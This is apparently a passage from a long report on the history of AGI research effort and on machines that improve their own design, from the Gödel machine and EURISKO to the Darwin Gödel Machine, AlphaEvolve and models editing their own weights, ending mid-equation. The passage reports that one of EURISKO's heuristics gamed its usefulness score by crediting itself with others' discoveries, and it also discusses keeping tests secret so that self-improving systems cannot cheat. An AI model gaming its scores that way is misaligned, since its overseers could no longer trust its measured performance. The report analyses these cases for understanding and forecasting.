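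Funding also discouraged work on general intelligence. In an interview with Discover magazine about his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky said that government agencies wanted applicants to state exactly what they would do in each month of a contract, which is hard to do for a kind of system nobody has built before. He told NOVA that companies could no longer start projects that would take ten years to pay off. Almost all his students became professors until the end of the 1970s, but almost none did afterwards, because universities had filled their faculty positions.

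John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to redefine AI. The new definitions left to humans some of the work that a human-level program would have to do itself. He thought students who took these definitions seriously were especially likely to be held back.

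Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems, also discourage work on general intelligence. Academics need publications and companies need impressive demonstrations, and a higher score on an existing benchmark provides both. Even a team that wants to build AGI can fall into what they call a "Narrow AI Trap". Suppose the team is building a system that should learn any subject, but its funders judge it on a set of medical questions. The programmers could raise the score within a week by writing special rules for drug names, but the gain would come from their own intelligence, and the system would be no better at learning chemistry. Without such rules, an early version of a general system would probably score worse than a specialised one, so its makers would have little to show for their work.

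This is the most convincing part of the historical case, because it explains the neglect without assuming that anyone was foolish or lazy. But the same incentives can also favour generality, as more or less happened with language models. Once one general model scores better and earns more money than many specialised ones, even researchers who care only about benchmarks and revenue have good reason to work on it.

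### A small field of its own

In the early 2000s some of the founders of AI called for a return to the original goal of human-level AI. Minsky told an audience at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and he complained that graduate students were wasting three years soldering and repairing little robots instead of making them smart (Kurzweil Library, *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*, 2003). In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), McCarthy wrote that human-level AI was still the eventual goal but that most research had much more limited aims. No program, he noted, could learn a branch of science from textbooks on the web, for example. Nilsson thought that reaching human-level AI might take another fifty years or longer.

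Younger researchers set up a field of their own. Pei Wang of Temple University gives its history in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026. Goertzel and Pennachin began compiling their book in 2001, and Voss and Jovanović report that Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined the name AGI for its title in 2002. Around 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. According to Wang, the group organised its own conferences because mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept its view of intelligence.

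Its members agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, and most believed that bundling specialised systems together could not produce a general one. They agreed on little else. Some wanted to copy the structure of the brain, some to model human thinking, and others to derive intelligence from mathematical principles. The group grew, and the survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) described it as a broad community. Yet *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) still placed AGI outside mainstream AI, with a few conferences and journals that others considered niche and rather philosophical.

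Minsky told Discover that, at a guess, 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks, 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction, and several thousand on using logic for common sense. He knew of only three or four who were studying how to reason by analogy, which he considered central to human thought. He did not say how he had reached these figures. More importantly, language models came from research on neural networks and statistical prediction, two fields that Minsky thought were making little progress because their methods were too simple, so his count of people working on analogy would have been a poor guide to when machines could use analogies.

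The best-known late statement of the claim appeared in 2018, when Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* quoted Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking" and were instead engineering what others had already invented. Moore expected big advances from improving existing methods. His remark was narrower than the headline, because a machine can be general without mirroring human thinking. OpenAI released its first GPT language model the same year.

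The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) rejected the premise that few researchers work on general intelligence. He wrote that human-level intelligence was probably the goal that attracted most researchers to AI during its first sixty years, and that they had not succeeded because the goal was very hard, not because they lacked effort or brilliance.

This disagreement matters for forecasting because more people and money should speed up progress if neglect was what slowed it, but might achieve much less if the problem is hard. Voss and Brooks could both be partly right about the history, since someone can enter AI hoping to build a mind and then spend a career on computer vision. Surveying researchers about their hopes would therefore have produced very different numbers from surveying them about their daily work.

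### The project counts of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has made the most careful attempt to count AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, and its update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72.

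Fitzgerald and colleagues read the field's journal and conference proceedings, searched the web and scholarly databases, and followed up readers' suggestions. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, neither of which the 2017 survey had used. They counted a project if it said it was working on AGI or was trying to build something that people would consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The project also had to have some public activity in the past three years, such as a paper or a blog post.

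The rise from 45 to 72 looks like growth of 60 per cent, but nearly all of it came from better searching. Of the 72 projects, 33 were already in the 2017 survey and 39 were new to the list. But 24 of those 39 had existed in 2017, and the earlier survey had missed them. The update also found one project that had been active in 2017 and had since stopped. The corrected figure for 2017 is therefore

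45 + 24 + 1 = 70,

and the real increase over three years was from 70 to 72. With the old search methods alone, the update would have added only 13 projects to the surviving 33, for a total of 46. By this measure the field was barely growing on the eve of the boom in language models.

Most of the projects were tiny. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted them into bands, mainly by the number of full-time staff:

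| Approximate full-time staff | Projects active in 2017 (corrected) | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 28 | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 21 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

The smallest projects appeared to be one person's hobby, while the largest had teams of over 100 and a lot of money and computing power. The four in the top size band were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss-based attempts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Even if the other 68 projects each had as many staff as their size band allows, together they would have employed fewer than 1,000 people. So the claim that only a small group worked on AGI was true in 2020 of research that its own researchers called AGI, and a few organisations probably did much of that research.

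The total is a lower bound, because the survey relied on public information and searched mainly in English. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that about six active projects might not yet be visible. They also excluded 39 projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. They suggested that some of these were using the term to attract attention, which would mean its reputation had improved considerably since Pennachin and Goertzel complained about it.

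A more important limit is how the survey treated deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were far too many to examine one by one and including them would have swamped everything else. They acknowledged that some people expected deep learning to lead to AGI. They also excluded Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, because it concentrated on narrow AI, although its researchers had helped to invent the Transformer in 2017.

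The survey therefore carefully measured how many people declared general intelligence as their goal, but it could not measure how many were doing work that would bring that goal closer. Its count left out part of the most important work of the period.

### Research effort in 2026

Since the 2020 survey, general intelligence has gone from a fringe to a mainstream stated goal of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already the two largest AI laboratories in the survey, now compete with other companies for the same staff and customers. In 2025 Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team. Investors also fund start-ups that aim to build self-improving AI. Researchers no longer risk much professionally by saying that general intelligence is their goal.

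Staff numbers have grown as well. Fitzgerald and colleagues described the largest teams of 2020 only as having over 100 full-time members, so an exact comparison is impossible. But Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at a leading AI company in 2026 in the thousands. One such company therefore employs more researchers than the 68 smaller projects of 2020 could have employed combined. Some of these researchers improve products, reduce running costs or test for safety rather than make models more general. Even so, the growth is large enough that the old description no longer holds in its original form.

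The huge sums that technology companies spent on data centres in 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence of research on general intelligence than they seem. This capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power supplies. The same computers are used to run experiments, train new models and serve customers, and companies seldom reveal how they divide computing time among these uses. A company could double its spending to serve twice as many customers without hiring more researchers. Still, computing power is a major input to modern AI research, so some of the money supports it. The spending shows that investors expect general-purpose models to be valuable, but it can't all be counted as research funding.

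Estimates of AGI research in China, for example, depend heavily on the method of counting. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only five AGI projects led from China in 2020. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead looked for Chinese scientific papers on abilities that might lead to AGI, such as memory, planning and common sense. It found 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, with more than 2,000 authors. It excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and did not focus specifically on language models.

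CSET's definition is broad, because a paper on recognising patterns in video could qualify even if its authors had no interest in general intelligence. But the definition also picked up work that a list of declared projects would miss. CSET also reports that China set up an institute for general AI in Beijing in 2020. That institute does not appear among the 72 projects in that year's survey.

### Whether work on language models counts

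Defenders of the old claim can accept these numbers and reply that the new researchers are working on the wrong thing. Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, that of the tens of thousands of people in AI only "a tiny number" were directly working on AGI. They count work only if it is a clearly identified step in a detailed overall plan to achieve AGI, and they say that research on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, does not qualify.

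Their main technical reason is that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge before anyone uses it, whereas a person keeps learning from experience. Training a neural network on something new can also make it worse at what it learned earlier. Voss and Jovanović think AGI must learn continually, form its own concepts and monitor its own reasoning. They favour a cognitive architecture, a design that specifies all the main parts of a mind and how they work together, and have proposed one themselves.

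The models of 2023 were weak at continual learning, and the complaint that few people were working on it directly may well have been fair. The further claim that language models fundamentally lack robust reasoning is hard to reconcile with how much they have since improved at mathematics and programming.

A more basic problem with the test is that nobody can be sure which plan leads to AGI until somebody has built it, so anyone who applies the test has to assume the answer to the question in dispute. If a company reached AGI by improving language models without a theory of the mind, the test would imply that almost nobody had been working on AGI just before it arrived. The leading companies also have something closer to a plan than they did in 2023. OpenAI has set target dates for an automated research intern and then an automated researcher, though this is a plan for automating research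 and not a theory of intelligence.

Wang's position is milder than that of these critics, with whom he is sometimes grouped. He objects that the media and large companies have led many people to equate AGI with language models, and that these people don't know about the alternatives. But his own list of representative AGI projects includes ChatGPT, which represents language models in general, alongside older projects such as Cyc. He leaves out IBM's Watson, which won a quiz show, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which won at Go, because they were not clearly aimed at AGI. So he counts work on language models as AGI research, and his complaint is that other approaches are neglected.

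Wang traces much of the dispute to different meanings of "general":

- If it means able to solve every problem that people can solve, Wang says, language models are the right path. Critics find this definition too centred on human behaviour.
- If it means able to solve every problem that a computer can solve, the model is AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly rational agent. It is exact, but no real computer can run it.
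- If it means able to attempt any problem the system can represent, the model is something like NARS, Wang's own system, which reasons with limited knowledge and resources. Critics find this definition vague.

Someone who adopts the last of these meanings can consistently say that very few people work on AGI today. The 2020 survey gives some support to the idea that the alternatives are shrinking. It found that academic projects fell from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, mainly because their leaders moved to other work or retired. However, the survey predates ChatGPT and does not cover the years after 2020.

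However AGI research is defined, far more people than in 2020 work for organisations that say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and they have far more computing power. These organisations also want to automate AI research, which an intelligence explosion would require. The old reassurance that nobody with serious resources was trying to build such a machine therefore no longer holds. Whether this work counts as AGI research matters only if the approaches that the critics favour turn out to be necessary, in which case the thousands of new researchers might be working on methods that won't lead to AGI.

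A better count could settle how neglected those approaches are. It would count researchers rather than projects, because a list that counts OpenAI and a one-person hobby once each is a poor measure of effort. It would apply the same rules to 2020 and 2026, and sort people by what they spend most of their time on: products and efficiency, better training of language models, abilities that critics say are missing, or entirely different designs. The companies would have to supply some of the figures, since job titles and published papers cover only part of what their staff do.

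If the number of researchers working on the missing abilities and on other designs had also grown several times over, the claim of neglect would be wrong even by the critics' own standard. If it had stayed at a few hundred while work on language models boomed, Voss and Jovanović would be right about where the effort goes, but they would still have to show that language models cannot reach general intelligence without the neglected work.

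## Can a machine improve its own design?

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a general machine repeatedly improving its own design. Programs that make useful changes to themselves have existed since around 1980, but it is still unclear whether such a program can keep improving itself, and whether it gets better at finding improvements as it does.

Theorists have mostly asked how a machine could be certain that a change to itself was good, while the people who built working systems gave up on certainty and tested each change.

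### The Gödel machine

The strictest design is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world by some ordinary method, for example by controlling a robot. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements it takes as true) that describe:

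- how the hardware carries out each instruction;
- the program's own code, including the proof searcher;
- whatever its makers know about the environment, including probabilities;
- the rewards and costs of events, and a utility function, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

Including the program's own code in the axioms is less circular than it sounds, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

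The searcher then produces possible rewrites together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which has the form

expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing with the old one.

When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. This may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine takes the first useful rewrite it can prove, but the proof has to account for better ones it might find later, because continuing with the old program includes continuing to search. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, waiting would be better than switching, and the target theorem would be false. By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine makes is therefore "globally optimal", in the sense that making it now beats waiting for an alternative. This result assumes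 that the axioms are consistent, and success is measured only by the utility function the machine was given. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, mainly because finding the proofs it needs could take too long. Schmidhuber's search method is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. Suppose the right program is ten instructions long and there are 50 possible instructions. The method may then take about 50¹⁰ times as long as that program. If the program needs 1,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take around 3,000 years to find the proof.

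Most useful changes may be impossible to prove useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes software. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody can derive the answer from axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and remarks that people couldn't do much with one either. That remark seems wrong, because programmers improve software all the time by trying things out.

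### Trusting a successor

A machine that requires proof has a further problem when it builds a successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The first agent needs a reason to trust all the later ones, and in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why it may not be able to find one.

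Suppose machine A acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It plans to build machine B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule. A cannot work out in advance everything B will do, so it has to reason in general terms: B will act only if T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so B's actions will be safe.

The trouble lies in the claim that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem says that, for any statement P,

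if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Suppose a machine could show, within its own formal system, that any proof of "it is safe to switch off the cooling system" would be reliable. The system would then already prove that statement, whether or not it was true. The same holds for every other statement, so a formal system that could prove all its own proofs reliable would prove everything, and its proofs would be no evidence of truth.

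This affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber says some changes, such as doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, may be easy to justify. But a faster searcher helps mainly by finding later rewrites sooner, so the machine seems to need a reason to think those rewrites will be good.

Several approaches partly avoid the obstacle. A can trust B if A reasons in a stronger system, with an added axiom that T is reliable. But B has to use the weaker system, and its own successor a weaker one still, so a machine that starts ten levels up has none left after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this loss of strength, though these had other drawbacks. Designers can also leave the proof checker permanently unchanged and let the machine rewrite everything else, which rules out some possible improvements but keeps the standard fixed.

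Another way is to settle for probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify its later self. Their simplest result is that if rewards depend only on outward behaviour, a plan that includes self-modification can't be better than one that produces the same behaviour without it.

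Demski and his co-authors find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later self. For an agent that decides step by step, their proof assumes that its separate decisions already fit together well. They call the results sketches. The results concern whether an agent would keep its design, not whether it could find a better one.

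Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from improving itself if it accepts good evidence in place of proof. Such a machine takes a small risk with every change, and the risks add up. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious, undetected damage, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites unharmed is 37 per cent. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to think that self-improvement can't happen, though it is a serious obstacle to guaranteeing safety over many generations.

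### EURISKO

Twenty years before Schmidhuber's paper, Doug Lenat built EURISKO, a program that changed its own methods without proving anything. Its predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, but then made few further discoveries. Lenat thought it needed new heuristics to go with its new concepts, so in EURISKO he stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, which let them examine and alter one another.

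EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game about fleets of spaceships. It helped Lenat win a national tournament in 1981 with a very odd fleet, and win again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat reviewed the program's results and steered it between runs. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40, and thought neither could have won alone.

One of the program's new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible score for usefulness by cheating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. He eventually had to keep the program from modifying one small part of itself, which was much like the fixed checker that can get a proof-based machine around Löb's theorem.

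In a 1984 paper, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why the program stalled. In AM, a mathematical concept was a few lines of code in the programming language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much longer programs, and a small change to one nearly always produced nonsense. EURISKO used a new notation that broke heuristics into smaller parts, which helped for a time. Lenat later put more of the blame on how little knowledge the programs started with. Once they had worked through the consequences of that knowledge, they had no source of new ideas, and this problem led him to Cyc.

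EURISKO improved its improver to some extent, since some of its new heuristics were useful for finding others. But almost everything known about it comes from Lenat's own accounts, and his part in the work makes it hard to say how much the program could have done alone. Language models have since removed both obstacles that he identified. They are trained on a large share of what people have written, and the changes they make to a program usually make sense.

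### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues took advantage of this in 2025. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but it tests every rewrite on programming tasks instead of proving that it is useful. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

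1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

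The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents improved by learning to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

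Two control experiments help explain these results. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents never made any themselves. Scores rose early but soon levelled off, which is evidence that the evolved agents were better at making improvements. In the other, the program kept only its latest version instead of an archive, and a single bad change could hold back everything after it. The archive mattered because the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

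The improved design also worked with other language models, as these SWE-bench scores show:

| Underlying model | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

But the language model never changed. The program could improve the model's tools and workflow, which helps only until the agent makes full use of what the model can do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave rewriting the agent's own training program to future work. People also chose the benchmarks, and the program could not change how it selected parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Its best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones. Nobody knows whether a longer run would have produced an agent that matched them.

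The method assumes that an agent that scores well will also be good at improving agents. A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology that included Schmidhuber found that this often isn't so. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*, a strong agent may have worse descendants than a weaker one. The group's Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the combined results of its descendants. Using the small model GPT-5-mini, it solved 61.4 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, more than the best human-designed agent for that model.

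*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from this work that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could do whatever the original Gödel machine does. But the true value depends on how an agent's descendants will turn out, so in practice a program can only estimate it from the descendants it has already tested.

### Making the improvement step editable

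In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turned test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the system change this procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. This matters most outside programming, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting programs, while improvement at a task such as writing poetry doesn't carry over in this way.

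The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the hyperagents' score on Polyglot rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a result about as good as the original Darwin Gödel Machine's. When predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, their score rose from 0 to 0.710. The starting agent was deliberately simple, so a more useful comparison is with an existing system that scored 0.630.

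The most important experiment tested the improver separately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics, and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents still built good agents. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes modifications, which had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking its own performance. So the system had learned something about improving agents that applied beyond the tasks it had practised on.

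This is the best published evidence of a program getting better at improving, but the underlying models stayed frozen, and people fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Speeding up the training of models

A system that could improve the underlying model would avoid the most obvious of these limits. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has done so in a small way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an imitation of natural selection. A language model changes some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and matrix multiplication code among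 its applications.

Much of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of matrix multiplication code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of a successor to the models it is built on.

The gain from one such improvement is also limited. If making the code 23 per cent faster saved 1 per cent of the total training time, that code accounted for only about a twentieth of it, so even reducing the code's running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent. Faster training does not by itself make the next model better at finding improvements, unless the company uses the computing time it saves to train a stronger model. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that each turn of this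 loop took months.

People also do more of the work than a description of the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical uses of AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions. They had to judge for themselves whether the score AlphaEvolve was trying to improve measured the right thing.

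In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). A person writes the agent's instructions in a text file. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

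These improvements carried over to a larger model. Karpathy's project tracks how quickly eight graphics chips can train a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, autoresearch found the changes on a model with 12 layers, and they cut the training time for one with 24 layers by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Apidog, a software company, reports that a later run cut it to 1.65 hours. Just before autoresearch's changes, the time had fallen from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly because a person suggested switching to a different set of training data.

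Some critics told Karpathy that automated methods for tuning models had existed for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. He was right about the difference, but as Kahn points out, the agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on. Improving the small model did not make the agent better at research. Karpathy expects all the leading companies to run larger versions of the loop, with many agents testing ideas on small models and moving the best ideas to bigger models.

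### Are the ideas any good?

John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that such experiments had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. METR (2026) looked for evidence on this in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In four of the records, an AI agent shares credit with a person.

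METR judged that all four agent records used shallow or moderately deep ideas, and that none came close to the best human contribution, a new training method that companies later adopted for large models. But recent human records were mostly similar, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One agent also found that the program was silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR does not know how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

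A lack of deep ideas may matter less than it seems. Of the 31-fold speed-up in METR's data, shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ones for only about 1.5. An agent that could find every shallow and moderate idea would therefore achieve a great deal without deep ones. But it might then run out of ideas, unless deep ones opened up new areas in which to find more shallow and moderate ones.

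Prime Intellect, an AI company, later set many newer models to work on a related contest and published everything they did. The aim was to train the model in as few steps as possible, starting from the contest's tuned baseline of 3,250 steps, which was not its record. GPT-5.6 Terra, which came 14th, reduced this to 3,214 and GPT-5.5 to 3,234, improvements of only about 1.1 and 0.5 per cent.

### Models that edit their own weights

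A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In November 2026 researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a much smaller model without training it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* explains that the small model already had the ability but kept getting stuck in loops of reasoning.

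Later that month, a model did the same to itself in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). The open model, which had 27 billion weights, was given its graded answers to practice problems and a programming environment that blocked all ordinary training. It could look at its own internal activity, change some weights and compare its answers before and after. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Much as in the MIT experiment, fewer of its answers hit the length limit.

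Size made a large difference. The version with 2 billion weights changed nothing, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. The largest could also repair a copy of itself after the researchers had overwritten some of the copy's weights with noise. It restored the copy from near-total failure to 83 per cent of the original's accuracy on image tasks, although it had tested the repair only on written mathematics problems.

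In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, a model submitted three edits over eight sessions, which improved its accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. They describe a model that keeps getting better, but the experiment does not really show this, because every session started from the original weights and no edit built on an earlier one. Three separate attempts would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. A stronger test would start each session from the last improved version and check whether the gains added up.

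### Does a machine have to understand itself?

In a July 2026 paper on introspection, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a reason why current systems stall. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann linked this threshold to self-reproduction, which needs a working machine and a description of that machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that lasting self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that to cross it a system needs introspection, the ability to simulate its own operation and work out what to change.

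They use Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to show that such a program is possible. It can obtain its own code, run a simulation of itself and then change any part. They also prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement, and that their design is equivalent in a certain sense to the Gödel machine. In their view, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models can report on some of what they do but don't have full access to their own workings.

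The mathematics shows that an introspective program can exist. The claim that current models fall below a threshold is separate, as the paper acknowledges. The evidence for that claim is weaker. When a model criticises and revises its own answers, for example, the gains fade after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse. This is better evidence that models need outside feedback than that they need self-knowledge, because even a complete description of a model's weights would not show whether its answer was right.

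Existing systems also suggest that a machine can improve itself to some extent with only partial self-knowledge. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its tools without access to its language model, and Fan's model improved after examining only parts of itself. Complete introspection might still be necessary for improvement that never stalls, but no experiment has tested this.

### A test for open-ended improvement

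None of these systems has improved its tools, its training and its underlying model together over many generations. Richard Socher, who runs the start-up Recursive, told an audience in Lisbon that a fully self-improving AI would have access to everything that shapes a model, from its training data to what happens after its release, but that people would still set its goals.

Suppose such a system redesigned and retrained itself for ten generations, with the same computing power each time and no help from people. Rising scores would not prove that it was getting better at improving itself, because a fixed method could also raise scores until it ran out of easy changes. Shrinking gains would not rule this out, because each generation faces a harder problem than the last.

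The experimenters could get round this by giving every generation the same extra task of improving a standard small model within a fixed budget. METR has suggested a similar test, in which agents start from a chosen point in a contest's history and are compared with the people who started there. If the first generation made the standard model 10 per cent more efficient, the fifth 15 per cent and the tenth 25 per cent, the system would clearly be getting better at improving models. If every generation managed 10 per cent, the system would still be producing better models, but its ability to improve them would not be growing. The experimenters would have to use a new but equally difficult model each time, so that later generations couldn't copy earlier answers, and keep the final tests secret so that the system couldn't cheat as EURISKO did.

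Researchers should also let the first generation keep making changes in a parallel run, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did in their control experiment. A self-improving line that kept pulling further ahead of that run on several different measures would be strong evidence of open-ended improvement, though no finite test could show that the improvement would never stop. If the two lines stayed close together, or the lead stopped growing after two or three generations even though the system could retrain its own model, sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

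## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

A self-improving system could stall because it makes the easy improvements first. Each improvement makes it better at research but may leave only harder problems to work on. Economists and computer scientists have written equations to compare these two effects, and researchers have recently tried to estimate the numbers in them.

### One equation with three outcomes

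Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let t be time. The simplest equation for feedback is

dA/dt = kA^r.

The left side is the speed at which A is rising. On the right, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how much the current level of A affects the speed. If r is 0, the level has no effect and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed.

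Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1. The solution is then:

- (1 + t/2)^2 if r = 0.5;
- e^t, where e is about 2.718, if r = 1;
- (1 − t/2)^−2 if r = 1.5.

The first solution, (1 + t/2)^2, grows at a rate of 1 + t/2, which is the square root of the solution, as the equation requires.

| Exponent r | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.5 | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 41 per cent longer |
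| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 29 per cent shorter |

With r at 1.5, A reaches 400 at t = 1.9 and 40,000 at t = 1.99. It grows without limit as t approaches 2, where the formula divides by zero. The same happens eventually for any r above 1, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. With r below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

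Near the borderline, the difference is hard to see. If r is 1.001, A becomes infinite at t = 1,000, but by t = 100 its growth rate has risen by only 11 per cent. Real measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect a change that small.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models of self-improvement start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth:

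dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

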